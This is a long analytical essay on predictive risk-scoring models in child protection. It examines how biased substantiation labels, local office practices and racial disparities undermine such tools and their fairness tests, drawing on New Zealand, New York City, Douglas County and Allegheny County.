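The three strongest predictors in the second prototype were whether other children in the family had been in contact with child protection, how long the caregiver had received benefits, and whether a parent had been in contact with child protection as a child. According to Keddell, the fourth strongest was the local child protection office, which the researchers assigned from the child's address.

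Keddell argues that the office's retention as a predictor reveals the influence of the offices themselves. The fitting program kept a predictor only if it remained statistically significant (p < 0.02) after adjustment for the others. She reasons that if the office were a proxy for real differences in risk, the other measures of need and risk should have made it redundant.

That would follow if the other predictors measured need fully, but they didn't. The model had no separate measure of neighbourhood deprivation, and it included a parent's addiction or mental illness only if the parent had claimed a sickness or invalid's benefit because of it. According to the feasibility study, the researchers added the office partly to account for such gaps, including local deprivation, the harm associated with a high density of alcohol outlets, and the availability of services. They also meant it to capture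 differences in how offices make decisions. If one town had more heavy drinking than another and the benefit records missed most of it, the office would still be a useful predictor even if both offices applied the same standard.

In the invented example, County A had 1,000 maltreated children and recorded 388 findings. If its caseworkers had followed County B's practices, it would have needed about 2,330 maltreated children to reach the same total. An analyst who saw only the total could not tell whether a county had more than twice as many maltreated children or caseworkers who substantiated maltreatment more readily.

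The office's rank therefore shows that place helps to predict findings, but not how much of this is due to practice. New Zealand's regional rates and the experiments with identical written cases make it likely that practice accounts for some of it. A stronger test would compare similar families on either side of an office boundary, or findings before and after a boundary moved. The answer affects how an agency should use the scores. Including the office sends help where it is needed if the office reflects unmeasured need, but if it reflects practice, a family's score rises because the family lives near an office that substantiates readily.

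A year before the feasibility study appeared, Fluke, Chen and Wulczyn (2013) raised a related problem in *Peer and Statistical Review of the Report*, their expert review of an interim version for the ministry. They questioned using substantiation as the main outcome. They also pointed out that the model assumed each risk factor had the same effect at every site, so its results would be true on average but not necessarily in any given place. They recommended a multilevel model, which allows effects to differ between places.

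The government's researchers tried a model that let effects vary by place. It improved predictions of maltreatment findings slightly and inconsistently, and it increased the over-representation of some groups among the children with high scores.

### Why one finding makes another more likely

Earlier contact with child protection was a strong predictor in New Zealand, as it is in many child-welfare models. This must be partly because maltreatment often recurs, but the agency's own behaviour can also link an earlier finding to a later one.

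Keddell gives several reasons. New Zealand's system alerted staff when a mother had a new baby after an earlier child's removal or substantiated case, so staff were more likely to notice maltreatment in that family. Many clinical definitions of abuse consider how long it has gone on, so an old finding can tip a borderline case toward substantiation. A caseworker may also worry more about being blamed if she closes a case on a family with a history.

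Suppose two families each have a 10% chance of maltreating a child in the next two years, but only one has an earlier finding. If the family without a finding maltreats a child, there is a 40% chance of an investigation, and the caseworker then has a 50% chance of substantiating the maltreatment. That gives a 2% chance of a correct finding. For the family the agency already knows, both chances are 60%, which gives 3.6%. The earlier finding nearly doubles the chance of a later one, even though both families are equally likely to maltreat a child. A model fitted to such records would give the earlier finding a large weight.

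Fluke and colleagues asked the New Zealand researchers to examine whether families with a history were at higher risk or just under closer surveillance. The prototype's results are not enough to tell which. Among the 3,000 children with the highest scores, 60% had a sibling or other child in the family who had been in contact with child protection, compared with 35% of children who had a finding by age two. Any strong predictor will be more common among the highest-scoring children than among all children with the label, so this gap is not itself evidence of bias. But if surveillance explains much of the link, a list of high-risk children will include too many from families the agency already knows and too few from families it doesn't.

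### When scores change the records

Using a model can strengthen or weaken this pattern. If staff act on the model's scores, their actions affect later records, and an agency that refits the model on those records will be training it partly on the effects of its earlier scores.

Wildeman's team recorded discussions of 207 referrals in Douglas County, Colorado, and found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In randomly chosen meetings, caseworkers could see a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years, but they were supposed to reach an initial view first. Overall, there was no significant association between scores and decisions. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they usually said that the tool relied too heavily on a family's history or lacked context.

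Both changed decisions involved high scores, 16 and 20. In each case, the team had planned to screen the report out but then asked for someone to look into it. If this were typical, feedback would be slow and would increase scrutiny of high scorers without reducing it for anyone else. But the recordings were made soon after the tool was introduced, and staff may come to use it differently.

Scores could affect findings more directly if caseworkers have them during an investigation. Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, studied about a million investigations in 121 counties that adopted risk-scoring tools. Most of the counties used a product that predicted another finding within 12 months and flagged any child with a score above 50%. A flag usually led to a closer review of the case and a second look by a supervisor. In the year after adoption,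 the share of investigated children with a finding fell by 0.8 percentage points overall but rose by 2.1 points among the riskiest tenth. If agencies refitted their models on these records, the children who already scored highest would appear even riskier.

The results suggest a rise in the top group but do not establish it. Eiermann compared each county before and after adoption, without a control group of other counties, so another change at the same time could have affected the results. Eiermann did not have the actual scores, and the risk groups came from a substitute model fitted to data from similar counties. The estimates for the ten groups also average to a small increase, which is hard to reconcile with the overall fall, although the study matched cases separately for each group.

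*Routinized Deference* studies tools that agencies use earlier, to screen reports. In national records from 2010 to 2023, it finds that substantiation rates fell by about 15% after counties adopted the tools, with no increase in investigations. It argues that caseworkers short of time defer to the tool and analyse cases less closely. That is possible, but the tools may also direct investigators to families with worrying histories and weak current evidence. Some counties may also have tightened their rules at about the same time. Whatever the cause, a model trained on the later records would have fewer substantiated cases to learn from.

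The strongest evidence that scores can change outcomes comes from a randomized trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports on 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. When supervisors could see the score, more of the highest-risk children entered foster care or received services. Foster care entries and services changed little for lower-risk children, and later maltreatment referrals fell.

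Because of these effects, a model retrained with removal as its label would score high-risk children even higher. If the label were a later report or finding, the model might score them lower than before, because someone had intervened. An agency that assumed children with lower scores no longer needed help could then withdraw the help that had lowered the scores.

### New York City's tool

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) has used a model since May 2018 to choose which open investigations get an extra review. The New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) describes how it works. Ten days into an investigation, the model scores each child for the chance of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. An investigation's score is that of its highest-risk child. A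 quality assurance unit reviews about 3,000 of the city's roughly 50,000 investigations a year, starting with the highest scores. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores.

This label leaves out neglect and emotional abuse, where findings seem to depend most on judgement, but this makes the outcome rare. According to an internal audit described in The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse*, the model's predictions about the cases it flags "are more likely to be incorrect than correct". The audit also found that the model identified past cases that ended in harm better than the agency's earlier criteria, such as a child under one or a caretaker who misused drugs or alcohol.

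The audited version used 279 variables, including the family's borough, zoning area and community district. Like New Zealand's offices, these locations could reflect real local dangers, local habits of reporting and investigation, or both.

Accounts of the model's original training data differ. The Markup reports that the model was trained on cases from 2013 and 2014. The previous year's edition of the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025) says that ACS trained it on investigations closed between April 2014 and April 2016 and tested it on the following year. Either way, every label predates January 2022, when the state raised its standard of proof.

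Both descriptions are now out of date. In 2025 ACS retrained the model on investigations closed between 2012 and 2022, partly "to tackle data drift resulting in part from policy changes and practices", according to the 2026 report. The training set had 815,284 observations and the test set 205,241. The report gives no accuracy figures for either version, so readers have to infer how the change in the law affected the model's accuracy.

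A higher standard should produce fewer findings, which would make the old model's probabilities too high. This may not have mattered much in practice, because ACS reviews a roughly fixed number of cases from the top of a ranked list, and the list would stay the same if every child's chance of a finding fell by the same proportion. The ranking would get worse only if the new standard affected some cases more than others. For instance, it might prevent a finding when the evidence is a child's word against a parent's but not when there is an X-ray.

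Retraining only partly solves this. Each label depends on findings over the next two years, so the labels for cases from before 2020 are based entirely on the old standard. If the cases were spread evenly over the period, these would make up nearly three-quarters of the new training data. The test cases come from the same years, so a good result on them would not show that the model predicts today's findings well. ACS gave the previous version a harder test in this respect, using cases later than those in its training data.

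The new version also scores families on CARES, the city's alternative response track, because a growing share of cases go there. The report describes the training data only as closed investigations. If the model learned little or nothing from CARES cases, it may be less accurate for them. The label could also miss later harm if a family's later case goes to CARES.

The old model may also have influenced the new one's training data. ACS used it to choose cases for review during the last four and a half years of the training period. At 3,000 a year, that would be about 13,500 investigations, mostly from the top of the list. After a review, a specialist can tell investigators to interview more people, refer the family to services or consult the agency's lawyers. These steps might expose abuse the investigators would otherwise have missed, or prevent abuse that would have produced a later finding.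 ACS told The Markup that it had not studied how the reviews affect the outcome of a case, so it is unknown whether they lead to more findings or fewer.

The label has also changed. The New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* for 2021 described the same tool as predicting abuse findings within 18 months, not 24. A longer window produces more positive labels from the same families, so scores from the two versions mean different things.

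Another ACS model is more exposed to the change in the law. The agency uses it to group its prevention-service providers by the risk level of the families they serve, so that it can compare their performance fairly. The model predicts any indicated investigation within two years, including for neglect. ACS retrained this model in 2025 as well, but on investigations from July 2010 to June 2019. The two-year outcome periods would have ended by mid-2021, before the new standard applied, so the training data don't reflect its effects. The groups might still be reasonable if the new standard reduced findings evenly.

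### Moving a model to another year or another place

Drift in the label does not always make a model's ranking worse. In New Zealand, the share of children with a maltreatment finding by age two rose from 2.3% of those born in 2007 to 2.8% of those born in 2010. This was part of a longer rise, much of which the feasibility study attributes to the police starting to notify child protection about every child present at a family violence incident they attended. From July 2010, incidents that needed no further action no longer counted as notifications, and findings of emotional abuse levelled off.

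The researchers built one model for each of four years of births and tested all four on the children born in 2007. The 3% of children each model scored highest included 8.2 to 9.1 times as many children with findings as a random 3% would have. The models from later years did at least as well as the one built on the 2007 births, even though the label had become more common. This is encouraging for an agency whose practices change gradually, but the test covered only one national agency and a few years.

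Moving a model between agencies is harder. If County B borrowed County A's model, the model would predict 388 findings, but the county would record 178. County B's analysts could lower all the scores to match the recorded total without changing how the children rank. This correction would be enough if caseworkers in County B were simply less willing to make findings of every kind.

Simply lowering every score would not correct a borrowed model if the counties treated types of maltreatment differently. Suppose one child has a 20% risk of neglect and another has a 10% risk of physical abuse. In a county that makes a finding in 30% of real cases of either type, they would score 6% and 3%. In a county that makes a finding in 30% of physical abuse cases but only 10% of neglect cases, they would score 2% and 3%, which reverses their order. Refitting the model on the second county's records would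 reproduce that county's order, but that order may be no closer to what its families need.

Developers trained Douglas County's tool on records from the rest of the Denver area and left out the county's own. The tool predicts removal rather than substantiation. Children with the top score had a 35% chance of removal within two years, compared with less than 5% for those with scores below 9. If Douglas County removed children more or less readily than its neighbours did, percentages learned from the neighbours would be wrong there. Wildeman's team studied how staff used the scores, not whether the percentages held. The county's screen-in rate fell by 8 to 10% between 2020 and 2025, so the kinds of cases it investigated may have changed.

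The effects of using a tool may not transfer from one county to another either. Eiermann found that changes in findings after a tool was introduced varied by county, and that population, poverty, funding and the share of children investigated did not explain the variation. One possible explanation is that caseworkers in different offices used the scores differently.

An agency that wants to use a model built elsewhere can at least test it on its own past cases first. If the scores rank those children well and match local substantiation rates, the model predicts local findings, though it may not predict harm.

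## Race, poverty and what fairness tests can show

Label errors can differ between groups of families as well as between counties. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, report that 53% of Black children in the United States experience a maltreatment investigation by age 18, compared with 28% of white children. Agencies also identified Black children as victims at a higher rate in 2019, with 13.8 victims per 1,000 Black children and 7.8 per 1,000 white children, according to Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*.

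Researchers agree that these gaps exist but disagree about whether Black children suffer more maltreatment, mainly because their families are more often poor, or whether people report and judge their families differently. If a model gives Black children higher scores on average, those scores would reflect a real difference in danger under the first explanation and other people's bias under the second.

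Most of the research compares Black and white children. Much less covers Indigenous families, although they are also over-represented in many places, as Māori families are in New Zealand. Some Native American children come under separate tribal systems and may be missing from the federal data. This is one reason *Racial/Ethnic Differences in Child Protective Services Reporting, Substantiation and Placement* (Drake, Jones and colleagues, 2023) left Native American children out of its analysis. In Michigan, hotline staff ask whether a report concerns a member of a tribe, and the state believes most of the children with no race on file are Native American.

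### Does poverty explain the gap?

*Racial Bias in Child Protection* (Drake, 2011) tested the two explanations against national data. Agencies received and substantiated reports about Black children at about twice the rate for white children. The gap in substantiated reports was broadly in line with racial gaps in infant mortality, low birth weight and premature birth. Bias among child protection staff cannot have produced those health gaps, because staff have no influence over these outcomes.

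The 2023 study extended the comparison to 2005–2019. It compared the Black–white gap in reporting with the gaps in four measures of social risk, such as child poverty and teenage births, and five measures of harm, such as infant mortality and homicide. The reporting gap was smaller than the gaps in both sets of measures, and Drake and his co-authors concluded that there was no evidence of over-reporting relative to these risks and harms. They also found that, in recent years, agencies were less likely to substantiate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. This analysis adjusted for the child's age and sex, the type of maltreatment, the source of the report and the income of households of the same race in the county.

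The comparison with poverty is weaker than it looks, because a gap in poverty should be larger than the gap in maltreatment it causes. Suppose that 30% of Black children and 10% of white children are poor, a threefold gap, and that poverty triples the risk of maltreatment. If the risk for a child who isn't poor is 1, the average risk is 1.6 for Black children and 1.2 for white children, only a 1.33-fold gap. A twofold gap in reporting would then be smaller than the gap in poverty but much larger than poverty could explain.

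The harm measures don't have this problem, but infant deaths and premature births also depend on medical care and the mother's health, so the gap in maltreatment could be larger or smaller than the gaps in those outcomes. The lower substantiation rate for Black families may mean that caseworkers treat them no more harshly than others, but it would also arise if people called the hotline about them on weaker evidence.

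The latest federal incidence study provides more direct support, finding that Black children were roughly twice as likely as white children to be harmed or endangered by maltreatment. But this evidence isn't fully independent of child-welfare agencies. The study includes children the agencies had investigated, and the professionals who told researchers about the other children also make many of the reports that agencies receive.

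### Unequal reporting and judgement

On the other side, legal scholar Dorothy Roberts and social work researcher Alan Dettlaff argue that the system treats the effects of poverty and racism as failings of Black parents, and that its decisions are unequal from the first call onward.

Some evidence on reporting comes from hospitals. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2022), an early draft of the 2026 paper, describes a study of children admitted with fractures. Doctors were more likely to look for further injuries, and to alert child protection, if the child was Black or Hispanic. Another study found that doctors missed abusive head injuries more often in white children. These studies are more than 20 years old, and critics object that doctors could see warning signs that the researchers could not. But if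 the pattern persists, some abused white children are labeled 0 because nobody looked for the abuse.

Mumpower and McClelland (2014), in *A signal detection theory analysis of racial and ethnic disproportionality*, tried to measure errors across the whole process by comparing agency figures for 2009 with the federal incidence study. Nationally, the incidence study implied that maltreatment had harmed or endangered 39.5 of every 1,000 children, while agencies made findings about 10.1 per 1,000. On those figures, 26% of maltreated children had a finding. Counting only children who had already been harmed, the incidence was 17.1 per 1,000 and the share with a finding was 59%.

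Signal detection theory distinguishes how well a system can tell one kind of case from another from how much evidence it takes to trigger a response. Both affect errors. Mumpower and McClelland found that the child-welfare system told cases apart about equally well for Black, white and Hispanic children, but that the amount of evidence needed to trigger a response differed markedly. Black children had higher rates of substantiated reports, unsubstantiated reports and unreported maltreatment. The researchers concluded that objective differences between the groups could not easily justify the difference in treatment.

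Their method counts every substantiated report as correct and every unsubstantiated one as a false alarm, though many unsubstantiated reports probably concern real maltreatment. Different thresholds also do not necessarily reflect bias. Where maltreatment is more common, a given suspicion is more likely to be right, so it can be reasonable to act on weaker evidence. Groups with more maltreatment would also have more missed maltreatment, even if people treated every group alike.

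The evidence on substantiation itself is mixed. Drake and his co-authors describe a 2011 study by Dettlaff and others that found no racial gap in one state after adjusting for income and other family characteristics. A gap appeared when the researchers also adjusted for the caseworker's own assessment of risk, which suggests that caseworkers substantiated reports about Black children at a lower level of assessed risk. Drake's team regards the result as fragile because it depends on that one adjustment. They also cite a 2020 study in which an 11% gap in substantiation shrank to 3% after modest adjustments.

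Studies of real cases can never adjust for everything a caseworker sees, but an experiment can hold the facts of a case constant. Enosh and Bayer-Topilsky gave child protection workers in Israel written cases that varied the family's social class and ethnicity. Workers were more inclined to recommend removal when the family was poor. Because the experiment measured removal recommendations, it does not show that the same workers would have substantiated more reports about poor families. A worker could believe that two children had suffered the same neglect and still think the poorer family was less able to fix the problem.

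### Comparing children at equal risk

Baron and his co-authors compared real decisions about Black and white children who faced similar risks. Michigan's hotline sends each call to whichever screener has been waiting longest, and local offices assign most investigations in rotation, so chance largely determines who handles a family. Some screeners' calls almost never lead to foster care, so nearly all the children in those calls stay at home. For each race, the share of these children whom the agency investigates again within six months gives an estimate of the risk for all children of that race. The researchers used these estimates to correct for differences in risk.

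Calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children at equal risk, a difference of 1.1 percentage points. Screeners were responsible for at most 19% of the gap and investigators for the rest. The gap was widest among children who would have faced another investigation if left at home. In this group, 8.5% of calls about Black children led to foster care, compared with 4.5% of calls about white children. For children at low risk, the gap was small and not statistically significant. The researchers therefore suggest that the system may be leaving some white children in dangerous homes.

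*Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) also found higher placement rates in national data for Black children at equal risk.

The Michigan study is the best evidence of unequal treatment, but it measures risk by repeat investigations, which are also agency decisions. The true disparity is larger than 55% if people over-report Black families, because repeat investigations then exaggerate the risk to Black children, and smaller if maltreatment of Black children more often goes unreported. The study also concerns screening and placement, not substantiation. Michigan investigators consider placement only after substantiating a report, so part of the gap could arise when they decide whether to substantiate, but the main results don't separate the two steps.

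Poverty and the hardships associated with it probably account for much of the racial gap in findings, and unequal treatment probably adds to gaps in at least some decisions. The evidence doesn't show how much each contributes, so a model's developer can't tell how much of the difference in scores is error.

### Equal harm, twice as many findings

Suppose two groups each have 10,000 children, of whom 1,000 suffer maltreatment. People report 60% of the maltreated children and 8% of the others in Group 1, but only 30% and 4% in Group 2. The agency investigates every report, and in both groups its caseworkers substantiate 50% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones.

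| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True reports | 600 | 300 |
| False reports | 720 | 360 |
| Correct findings | 300 | 150 |
| Mistaken findings | 72 | 36 |
| Total labels of 1 | 372 | 186 |
| Share of findings that are correct | 81% | 81% |
| Share of maltreated children with a finding | 30% | 15% |

An auditor who reviewed the agency's cases would find nothing wrong, because caseworkers substantiate 28% of reports in both groups and 81% of their findings are correct in both. But a model trained on these labels would give children in Group 1 an average score of 3.7%, about twice the 1.9% average in Group 2. The entire difference would come from hotline reporting.

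### Why the usual tests miss this

Fairness tests check whether a model works equally well for different groups. One common test is calibration within each group. Others compare false negative rates (the share of children with the label whom the model fails to flag), false positive rates (the share without the label whom it flags), or the share of flagged children who turn out to have the label. All of these tests assume that the label correctly records whether a child was maltreated.

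Suppose each group contains 2,000 children with a 30% risk of maltreatment and 8,000 with a 5% risk, and a model can tell the high-risk children from the low-risk ones. Trained on the labels above, it would score the high-risk children at 9.6% in Group 1 and 4.8% in Group 2. Both scores are perfectly calibrated, because they match the shares of high-risk children in each group who get a finding. If the agency gave extra attention to children scoring above 5%, it would flag all 2,000 high-risk children in Group 1 and none in Group 2.

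A test of error rates would show a difference, since the tool would miss 49% of the labelled children in Group 1 and all of them in Group 2. But the developer could reply that when an outcome is more common in one group than another, an imperfect model that is calibrated for both generally cannot also have equal error rates. Though mathematically correct, that explanation would be misleading here, because the group with more recorded maltreatment does not have more actual maltreatment.

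Suppose the agency instead flags the 2,000 highest-scoring children in each group. This list is much fairer, since 30% of the flagged children in each group are maltreated. Yet only 4.8% of those flagged in Group 2 would have a finding, compared with 9.6% in Group 1. The improved tool would seem to flag Group 2's children on half as much evidence, and an auditor might well recommend going back to the old one.

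Testing a model against the findings cannot show whether Group 1 really has twice as much maltreatment, even with more data of the same kind. Suppose that only 500 children in Group 2 suffer maltreatment, and that people report 60% of them and 3.8% of the others. The agency would again receive 300 true reports and about 360 false ones, and make 186 findings. But this time Group 1 really would have twice as much maltreatment, and the model would be right to score its children higher. Drake's side of the dispute thinks the real world is more like this second version, and Roberts's side thinks it is more like the first.

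### How little hidden bias it takes

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova calculated how large such errors must be to overturn a fairness result in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020). Their examples come from criminal justice, where new arrests are used as a proxy for new crimes. They assumed that some white defendants had reoffended without being caught, and calculated the best and worst cases for each number of hidden offenders.

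COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10, seemed well calibrated by race when tested on arrests (p = 0.49). It would have failed the test if just 20 more white defendants, all with a score of 8, had reoffended without being arrested. If such hidden cases were limited at each score to a tenth of the known ones, it would have taken 30 to make the tool fail.

The errors can also make a sound tool look biased. A second tool, built on Pennsylvania sentencing data, appeared to overestimate the risk for white offenders. It would have passed the same test if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders had reoffended without being arrested, meaning that police had missed 6.9% of white reoffenders.

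Fogliato and colleagues tested whether COMPAS's error rates would still differ between Black and white defendants if both groups truly reoffended equally often. They equalised the reoffending rates by assuming that some white defendants had reoffended without being arrested. The gaps in error rates grew under most of the possible assumptions about which defendants these were. The AUC was about 0.69 for both groups when measured against arrests, but if 5% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, the true figure for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76.

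These are extreme cases, and hidden offenders are unlikely to all have the same score. The calculations also assume that there are no false arrests. In child protection, some findings are mistaken, and hidden cases are far more numerous than in these calculations. On Mumpower and McClelland's broader measure, about three maltreated children have no finding for every child who has one. A modest difference between groups in who goes unnoticed could therefore reverse the result of a fairness test.

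### What outside data would have to show

To choose between the two versions of the example, a researcher would need to know, for each group, how often maltreated children get a finding and how often other children do. Agency records can't supply either figure because they don't identify maltreated children whom nobody reported.

Researchers could tell the two versions apart by assessing a random sample of children from each group, whether or not anyone had reported them. With 1,000 children per group, they should find about 100 maltreated children in each if the first version is true, and about 100 in one group and 50 in the other if the second is. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large. The assessment would be difficult because it would have to detect maltreatment equally well in both groups, and parents who have reason to fear the agency may be less open with a stranger asking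 about their children.

The federal incidence studies come closest to an independent measure of maltreatment, but they produce totals for whole groups. To check a model's calibration, researchers need an independent measure for the same children the model scored. They can then test whether a score of 10% means the same danger for a Black child as for a white one. Hospital and death records can sometimes be linked to those children's scores, but they capture only certain kinds of harm.

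Researchers also need to know which group each child belongs to. Michigan's screeners usually take a child's race from a state database, where an earlier investigator may have entered it. *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) develops methods for estimating how mistakes in recorded race affect measured disparities.

Without outside data, an agency can still publish how much reporting would have to differ between two groups to change the conclusion of its fairness test, as Fogliato and colleagues did. If a small difference would be enough, the agency shouldn't describe the tool as fair based on that test.

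### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

Some researchers instead study whether a tool makes decisions more or less equal than they were before. The main test has been in Allegheny County, whose tool predicts removal rather than substantiation. About half of the county's referrals involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of its residents are Black.

The 2026 study by Rittenhouse and her co-authors covers 79,725 general protective referrals, the kind that staff may screen out, from 2010 to 2019. Before staff began using the tool in August 2016, they were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral involving a Black child. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points (31%) smaller. Among referrals with the same score and similar characteristics, the gap fell from 6.4 points to 3.3.

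Most of the change was among referrals scoring 18 to 20, where the racial gap shrank by 6.0 points, or 65%. The county's tool recommends an investigation by default for most of these families, and a supervisor must approve screening one out. The default leaves less room for individual judgement, and differences between screeners in how they treated Black and white families also narrowed. The overall gap fell sharply in the first year and then partly widened again, but the improvement among the highest scores persisted.

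The racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 percentage points, or 48%. The comparison group for this estimate was reports that the county must always investigate, which helps rule out other changes in the county at the time as the cause. The result was statistically significant only at the 10% level.

Decisions seem to have improved for both groups. The share of referrals that staff screened out but in which a child entered foster care within six months fell from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black families and from 1.5% to 1.2% for white families. Investigations that ended without a substantiated allegation also became less common in both groups.

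These results deserve some caution. Two of the three researchers built the tool for the county and still work with it. The 2022 draft used a different comparison and found no significant effect on the overall screening gap, though it found a large effect at the highest scores. The published screening estimate also depends on the assumption that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool. Data from before 2016 support that assumption but cannot prove it.

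Even if the tool did narrow the gap, its label could still be biased. In the example of two groups with equal maltreatment, staff might have investigated three times as many children in Group 1 as in Group 2 before the tool arrived. A tool trained on the biased findings would rate Group 1 twice as risky. If staff followed it, the gap would shrink from threefold to twofold, which would be fairer, but the tool would still exaggerate Group 1's risk relative to Group 2's by a factor of two.

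The Allegheny researchers tried to deal with this by comparing Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. They found the unjustified part of the screening gap fell from about 9 or 10 percentage points to 6 or 7. But they measured that potential by later foster care placement, and Baron's team found unequal treatment in that kind of decision in Michigan. If Allegheny also removes Black children more readily than white children at equal risk, the method will overstate the risk to Black children and understate the remaining unfairness.

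This also helps to reconcile the study with a more critical one. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and others, 2022) compared Allegheny's actual decisions with those the tool would have made alone, and found that staff had made the outcome more equal. Rittenhouse and her co-authors reply that the county never meant the tool to work without people. Both findings can be true, because staff using the tool may treat families more equally than either staff without it or the tool alone.

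### Complaints to the Justice Department

According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Oregon stopped using a screening algorithm after concerns that it could disproportionately affect Black families, and California dropped plans for one partly because of similar concerns. Associated Press journalists reviewed tools in several states and raised doubts about their reliability and their effect on racial disparities. *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023), from the human rights data group HRDAG, argues that Allegheny County's tool unfairly flags some parents as high risk.

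The federal inquiry that followed was mainly about disability. In January 2023, the Associated Press (2023) reported that several people had filed civil rights complaints about the Allegheny tool the previous autumn. Two of its sources said that lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had urged them to submit formal complaints about possible bias against people with disabilities. Such bias could enter through the label or through the predictors, for example if a parent's use of mental health services raised a family's score. The department does not appear to have announced any outcome.

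## Removal, repeat reports, injuries and deaths as other outcomes

Developers who distrust substantiated findings can train a model on a different outcome. Child welfare databases also record repeat reports and removals into foster care, while hospital and death records contain injuries and deaths. None of these outcomes is the same as maltreatment, and they differ in how closely they reflect harm to a child, how much the agency controls whether they happen, how common they are, and whether people in different places record them the same way.

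The table compares them on these points. Its figures describe children reported to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and come from the county Department of Human Services' 2017 account of its screening tool.

| Outcome | Link to harm | Who decides | How common | Recorded alike everywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat report | Loose, since some calls arise from custody disputes | Callers | 49% of children within two years | No; it depends on who must report and who chooses to |
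| Removal | Closer, since someone judged the home unsafe | Agency and court | 9% within two years | No; it depends on local practice and resources |
| Injury treated in hospital | Direct for physical harm, but most injuries are accidents | Parents, who seek care, and doctors, who record a cause | Assault injuries: 0.2% of the lowest-scoring children, 3.1% of the highest | Fairly well for the injury, less well for its cause |
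| Death or critical injury from maltreatment | Closest | Officials, who decide on the cause | 21 usable cases in about five years | Better than the others, but the cause may be in doubt |

### Why Allegheny chose removal and repeat reports

When researchers began designing Allegheny County's tool in 2014, substantiation was an obvious candidate for the outcome it would predict. Their leader, Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, had already trained a New Zealand prototype to predict it. But Allegheny's hotline staff would use the tool only for reports on the state's less serious legal track, which lacked a "very meaningful definition of substantiated maltreatment", according to the county's Department of Human Services.

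The researchers then considered deaths and critical injuries from maltreatment. They found 21 children who had been reported at least 50 days before such an event, a gap chosen so that the call and the event would not concern the same incident. Staff had screened out the calls about 10 of these children, the kind of mistake the county hoped to prevent, but the researchers judged the number too small for a model to learn from.

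They chose two outcomes, one for each decision a screener can make. If staff screened a report out, one model predicted whether anyone would report the child again within two years. If staff screened it in, a second model predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. They reasoned that good decisions to screen out lead to few repeat reports, and good decisions to screen in reach the families with the most serious problems.

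Screeners saw only the highest score that either model gave any child on the call. If a family's highest removal score was 12 and its highest re-referral score was 15, screeners saw 15. Two families with the same score could therefore have quite different problems.

Version 2, which replaced this arrangement in late 2018, predicted only removal. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that a high re-referral score could reflect a custody dispute in which relatives kept calling about the same issue. Reporting was also the stage with the widest racial disparity, so a model that predicted reports tended to over-represent Black children. Screeners found that high re-referral scores often did not match the cases they thought worth investigating.

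The developers also checked both sets of scores against hospital records and found that the re-referral scores added no information about injuries beyond what the removal scores provided. This is the most persuasive evidence for the change, because neither model was trained to predict injuries.

Changes in the law also affect repeat reports. In late 2014 Pennsylvania expanded its list of mandated reporters and changed its definitions of maltreatment, and the number of reports rose. Calls made in early 2014 had two-year outcome periods that extended past these changes. For those calls, the re-referral AUC in the model the county adopted was 0.70, compared with 0.71 to 0.73 for earlier years. Chance could explain a drop that small, but the developers saw no similar decline in the removal model's performance.

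### The risk nobody can observe

The developers wanted to know each child's latent risk, meaning the chance of future harm if nobody stepped in. Whichever event they chose to predict, past records contained only observed risk, which is what happened after staff had investigated some families, helped some and removed some children. Better records would not solve this problem. Analysts who predict hospital readmissions can study patients who received no follow-up care, but Allegheny had no such group. Staff had investigated about half of the children and had also used the children's circumstances to decide not to investigate the rest.

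If the label is a later injury, families the agency has helped may look safer in the records than they would have been without help. If the label is removal, intervention can instead make families look riskier, because an investigation puts a caseworker in a position to seek a removal. In Allegheny, 13% of screened-in children entered foster care within two years, compared with 5% of screened-out children. Part of that gap must come from staff correctly choosing the more worrying reports, and part may come from the investigations themselves.

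The developers trained the removal model only on children whom staff had screened in, which for version 2 meant 45,801 of 82,211 records. This stops the model from merely learning which calls staff accept. But the county uses the model to score every call on the less serious track, including those that staff would once have screened out.

Suppose 100 families have identical records, and staff investigate the 40 with the most alarming allegations. Eight of those investigations (20%) lead to a removal. Investigating the other 60 families would have led to only three removals (5%). A model trained on those investigations without the allegations will score all 100 families at 20%, although the correct figure for the whole group is 11%. Version 2 used the allegations, which Version 1 did not. That should shrink this error, but a screener still hears details that nobody enters as a code.

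### Removal is a decision too

A removal is a decision by an agency and a court, so it has some of the same faults as a finding. Font and Maguire-Jack's national study found more placements where agencies had recently lost funding, and Baron's team found that Michigan placed Black children more often than white children at equal risk. A model trained on removals could learn both patterns.

The developers accept in principle that the model may predict how the system will respond rather than the underlying danger. The version 2 report by Vaithianathan and colleagues describes these as "valid concerns". However, Allegheny County's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", which is not what the developers trained the model to predict.

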